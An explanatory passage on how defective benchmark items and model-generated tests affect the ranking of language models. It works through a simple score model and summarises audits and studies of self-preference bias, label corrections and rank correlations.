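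## Do faulty items change which model looks best?

Many people who consult a benchmark care more about which model comes first than about the exact scores. A test with many defective items can still rank the models correctly if the defects affect every model about equally.

### How defects enter a score

A tested model's score has one part from sound items and one from defective items:

observed score = (1 − d) × score on sound items + d × rate of matching the key on defective items

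Here d is the defect rate. Suppose it is 15%, and model A is slightly better than model B on sound items:

| | Score on sound items | Matches bad keys | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 81.0% |
| Model B, same matching rate | 88% | 30% | 79.3% |
| Model B, higher matching rate | 88% | 50% | 82.3% |

If models A and B both match 30% of the faulty answer keys, A still leads, but by 1.7 points instead of 2. If A matches 30% and B matches 50%, B leads.

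B overtakes A only if its rate of matching the bad keys exceeds A's by more than (1 − d)/d times A's lead on sound items, where d is the defect rate. If A leads by 2 points, that threshold is about 11 points at a defect rate of 15% and 38 points at 5%. If A leads by 10 points, it is about 57 points even at a defect rate of 15%.

By the same reasoning, defects alone can't explain an observed lead larger than d, because two matching rates can't differ by more than 100 points. If 15% of items are defective, defects alone can't explain a 16-point lead, though sampling error still could, but they may explain a 2-point lead.

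Raters for Do and colleagues found 5.5% of the sampled Wikipedia questions defective. On questions that need only one fact, GPT-5 scored 39.4% without documents and GPT-4.1 scored 28.3%, a lead too large for defects to explain. With retrieved documents, they scored 83.5% and 82.5%. Defects could explain this smaller lead if GPT-5 matched the answer keys of defective items at least 18 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1 did. That is unlikely, because 10 of the 11 defects were badly formed questions and only one was an invalid answer.

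### Why one model might match more bad keys

Some faults help every model. For example, any model could answer the clinic question about the pancreas from general knowledge. But a wrong answer key favours a model that makes the same mistake.

A model's training data may also have included the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses statistical patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The audit then measures how often each model agrees with the labels that are probably wrong, because unusually high agreement can be a sign of leaked answers or over-optimisation for the benchmark.

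A model's answering habits can also affect its score. Do and colleagues included questions with a false assumption, which the model should point out. Without documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored 39.5% on these and GPT-5 only 24%, but DeepSeek-R1 tended to say that any question had a false premise. A faulty answer key could reward a habit in the same way, though these items weren't defective.

The most worrying case is a test written by one of the models it ranks. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of maths and language understanding, then take all the tests. To allow for differences in difficulty, the team divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, then subtracted the same ratio on a human-written test. On their own tests, the models gained an average of 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference group averages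 70%, those gains are about 7 and 4 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to separate the causes. To measure the effect of a familiar style, they had each model reword human-written questions. To measure the effect of wrong keys, they had each model write its own answer keys for human-written questions. To measure the effect of topic, they had another model, o3-mini, reword and answer the generated questions. In maths, the effect of wrong keys was 0.092, compared with 0.025 for topic and 0.021 for style. In language understanding, wrong keys made up about 80% of the three effects combined. Models apparently tend to make the same mistake when they write a key and when they later answer the question.

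This is direct evidence that matching rates can differ enough to matter. But the models in that experiment wrote keys by answering the questions unaided. A model that takes its key from a passage should make fewer errors, so the effect is probably smaller for document-based items.

Mixing tests from several models removed most of the advantage. In maths, it cut the advantage from 0.100 to 0.022, after other repairs had reduced it much less. Dilution explains much of this, since a model that wrote a third of the items keeps only about a third of its advantage. Mixing doesn't repair the items themselves. Even with every repair in place, o3-mini judged only 89% of the keys correct, up from 88%.

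### An advantage without wrong keys

In the simple model, the score on sound items is fixed, but that score can depend on which LLM wrote them. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this with translation, which needs no answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated the texts into English.

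When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on texts it had written than on texts by the other two models. The advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places when the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, and each model then ranked itself first.

Poor text was part of the problem. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara were heavily repetitive, and models did better on their own repetitive texts than their competitors did. A rater who knew the language would probably have rejected many of these items. Models' advantage on their own items largely disappeared when they wrote the texts in English and then translated them into the other languages. On English chat prompts, two of the three models showed almost no advantage, though GPT-4.1 still ranked itself 0.2 places too high.

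Xu and colleagues also had the three models rank three weaker ones, and all three produced the same order. A biased test can therefore be good enough to rank models that differ widely, even if it is too unreliable to rank models of similar ability.

### What happens when someone fixes the items?

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected a benchmark to see whether the ranking of 16 systems that turn questions into database queries would change. On average, the corrections changed 16.4 of a system's answers from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Twelve systems' scores rose, four fell, and the order changed significantly. The answers that went from right to wrong had matched bad keys, as in the simple model.

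Corrections to a test of difficult photographs had less effect on how the models ranked. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% once the team accepted additional correct labels. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90, so about 95% of pairs kept their order and around 260 pairs switched. The corrections also reversed a finding about 22 models that match images with text. They had seemed to do worse on the difficult photographs than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but they did better than predicted once the answers were corrected.

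*BenchMarker* removed items instead of correcting them. The team ran ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, then dropped every item that appeared to break at least two of 19 rules for writing clear questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 slipped to second and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. The rank correlation between the new and original orders was 0.927, compared with 0.986 when the team removed the same number of items at random. Removing items that had appeared online, or whose answers models could guess from the options, changed no ranks.

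Gemini 2.5 Pro's move to first place is weak evidence that it was the best model. Its lead over GPT-5 was only 0.3 points, and language models had flagged the items removed for breaking the rules. Gemini agreed best with human labels on writing errors overall, so it presumably flagged many of the items whose removal put it first. If it tends to flag questions it has trouble answering, removing them may have given it an advantage. Some of the rules, such as avoiding "none of the above", also concern style more than validity.

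The same audit found that generated material can add serious faults to an existing test. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with extra wrong options written by language models. The share of items flagged for having a "wrong" option that was correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The marked answer is "zero", but a generated option says "does not change", so two models that know the answer can get different marks.

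Another approach is to remove the items that models find hardest. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of conversations, planted a flaw in one conversation of each pair, and asked 21 models to find it. Human auditors found that wrong labels were concentrated among the hardest pairs, so the team removed those pairs. This takes little effort, but it probably also removes some sound, difficult items, which are the most useful for telling strong models apart.

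### Generated copies of human benchmarks

Some teams validate a whole generated test by checking that it ranks models in the same order as a human-written one. *YourBench* recreated seven MMLU subjects, using a few Wikipedia pages for each, for less than $15 in total. Eight models took both versions. The rank correlation between their average scores was 1.00, but across all 56 combinations of model and subject it was only 0.30.

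The lower figure looks worse than it is because it mixes differences between models with changes in each subject's difficulty. The virology copy was easier than the original for seven of the eight models, while the social science copy was much harder. The rank correlations calculated from the published scores are between 0.81 and 0.93 within astronomy, social science, virology and world religions.

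The perfect correlation, however, is less reliable than it looks. The averages printed in the paper's table don't match its subject scores, and by the printed averages Qwen1 72B and Qwen2.5 7B swap places. With averages recalculated from the subject scores, the two models stay in order but are only 0.24 points apart on the copy. Each average has a standard error of about 1 point, so another set of questions could easily reverse them.

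Majurski and Matuszek (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. They took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human-written questions, and had 13 models write new questions from the same passages. The 13 models then answered both sets. The main result was for multiple-choice questions from a mix of five generators. The rank correlation was 0.91, and the accuracy correlation, which measures how well scores on the generated questions track scores on the human ones, was 0.74.

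| Generator | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open-ended | Accuracy correlation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of five models | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

With only 13 models, the 95% interval around 0.91 is roughly 0.71 to 0.97. The mix did much worse on open-ended questions, at 0.61. Llama 4 Maverick had also reworded most of the human-written questions and added wrong options. That could have favoured Maverick's own questions, although using other models for the rewording made little difference.

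Maverick also rated how well each generated question was grounded in its passage. In a second experiment, which recreated six MMLU-Pro subjects from open textbooks, the two authors reviewed 120 questions and found that 111 (92.5%) had a correct answer but only 104 (86.7%) were fully supported by the textbook. Model scores on the recreated version still had a rank correlation of 0.83 with scores on the original.

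The kind of fault may explain why the ranking held up. In many of the unsupported items, the generator had added correct information that the textbook left out. In one, the textbook mentioned an "oxide layer" on stainless steel and the answer key gave "chromium oxide". The reviewers marked this as wrong, but a model with chemistry knowledge would probably give the same answer. Such items can rank models well by general knowledge even though they don't properly test what is in the source.

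### Can a matching ranking replace item checks?

One argument for relying on rankings is that they take less work than human ratings. A team can run eight models on two tests in an afternoon, whereas *YourBench* needed 6,000 human ratings to estimate its validity rate. Many users also want rankings from a benchmark, and comparing scores can reveal problems that raters don't look for. GPT-4.1 mini's questions were so long and detailed that nearly every model scored close to 100%. A rater could reasonably approve each question as clear, correct and answerable, but the accuracy correlation of 0.28 shows that something is wrong with the test.

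However, a matching ranking is very weak evidence of how many items are defective. If every model matches bad keys at the same rate, the observed score is a linear function of the score on sound items. Both correlations would then be 1.00, apart from sampling error, whether 5% or 50% of the items were defective.

Seven of the models scored between 80% and 92% on the original social science questions and between 46% and 52% on the copy in *YourBench*, with much the same ranking. The new questions may be harder, but the scores would look similar if nearly half of the answer keys were wrong. Someone has to read the questions to find out. People rated 2,000 questions for *YourBench*, but those came from other documents.

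A ranking check is also easy to pass when the models differ widely. The eight models in the MMLU comparison ranged from Llama 2 7B, which averaged 50% on the original, to models that scored above 80%. Getting most of that order right doesn't show that the test can separate two leading models a point apart, where defects matter most. Majurski and Matuszek say their method isn't yet suitable for frontier models.

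The check also needs a good human-written benchmark on the same subject, and teams often generate a test because none exists. Even when there is one, it may be a poor standard. Yuan and colleagues found that some models did relatively worse on generated tests than on human-written ones, and traced this to leaked questions that had inflated the human-test scores. A sound new test should give different results from a leaked one. *BenchMarker* flagged 22% of items in MMLU-Pro for having a second correct option, and both Yuan and colleagues and Majurski and Matuszek used MMLU-Pro for comparison.

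Human verdicts on items allow a more direct test that needs no other benchmark. A team can count how often each tested model matched the key on the items that raters rejected. Suppose raters reject 300 of 2,000 randomly chosen items, and two models each match about 30% of the rejected keys. The difference between their matching rates then has a margin of error of about 7 points. Because rejected items make up 15% of the total, a 7-point difference on them would change the gap in final scores by only about 1 point, which is too little to erase a 3-point lead. The calculation covers only the faults that raters caught, and a model related to the generator may gain most from the ones they missed.
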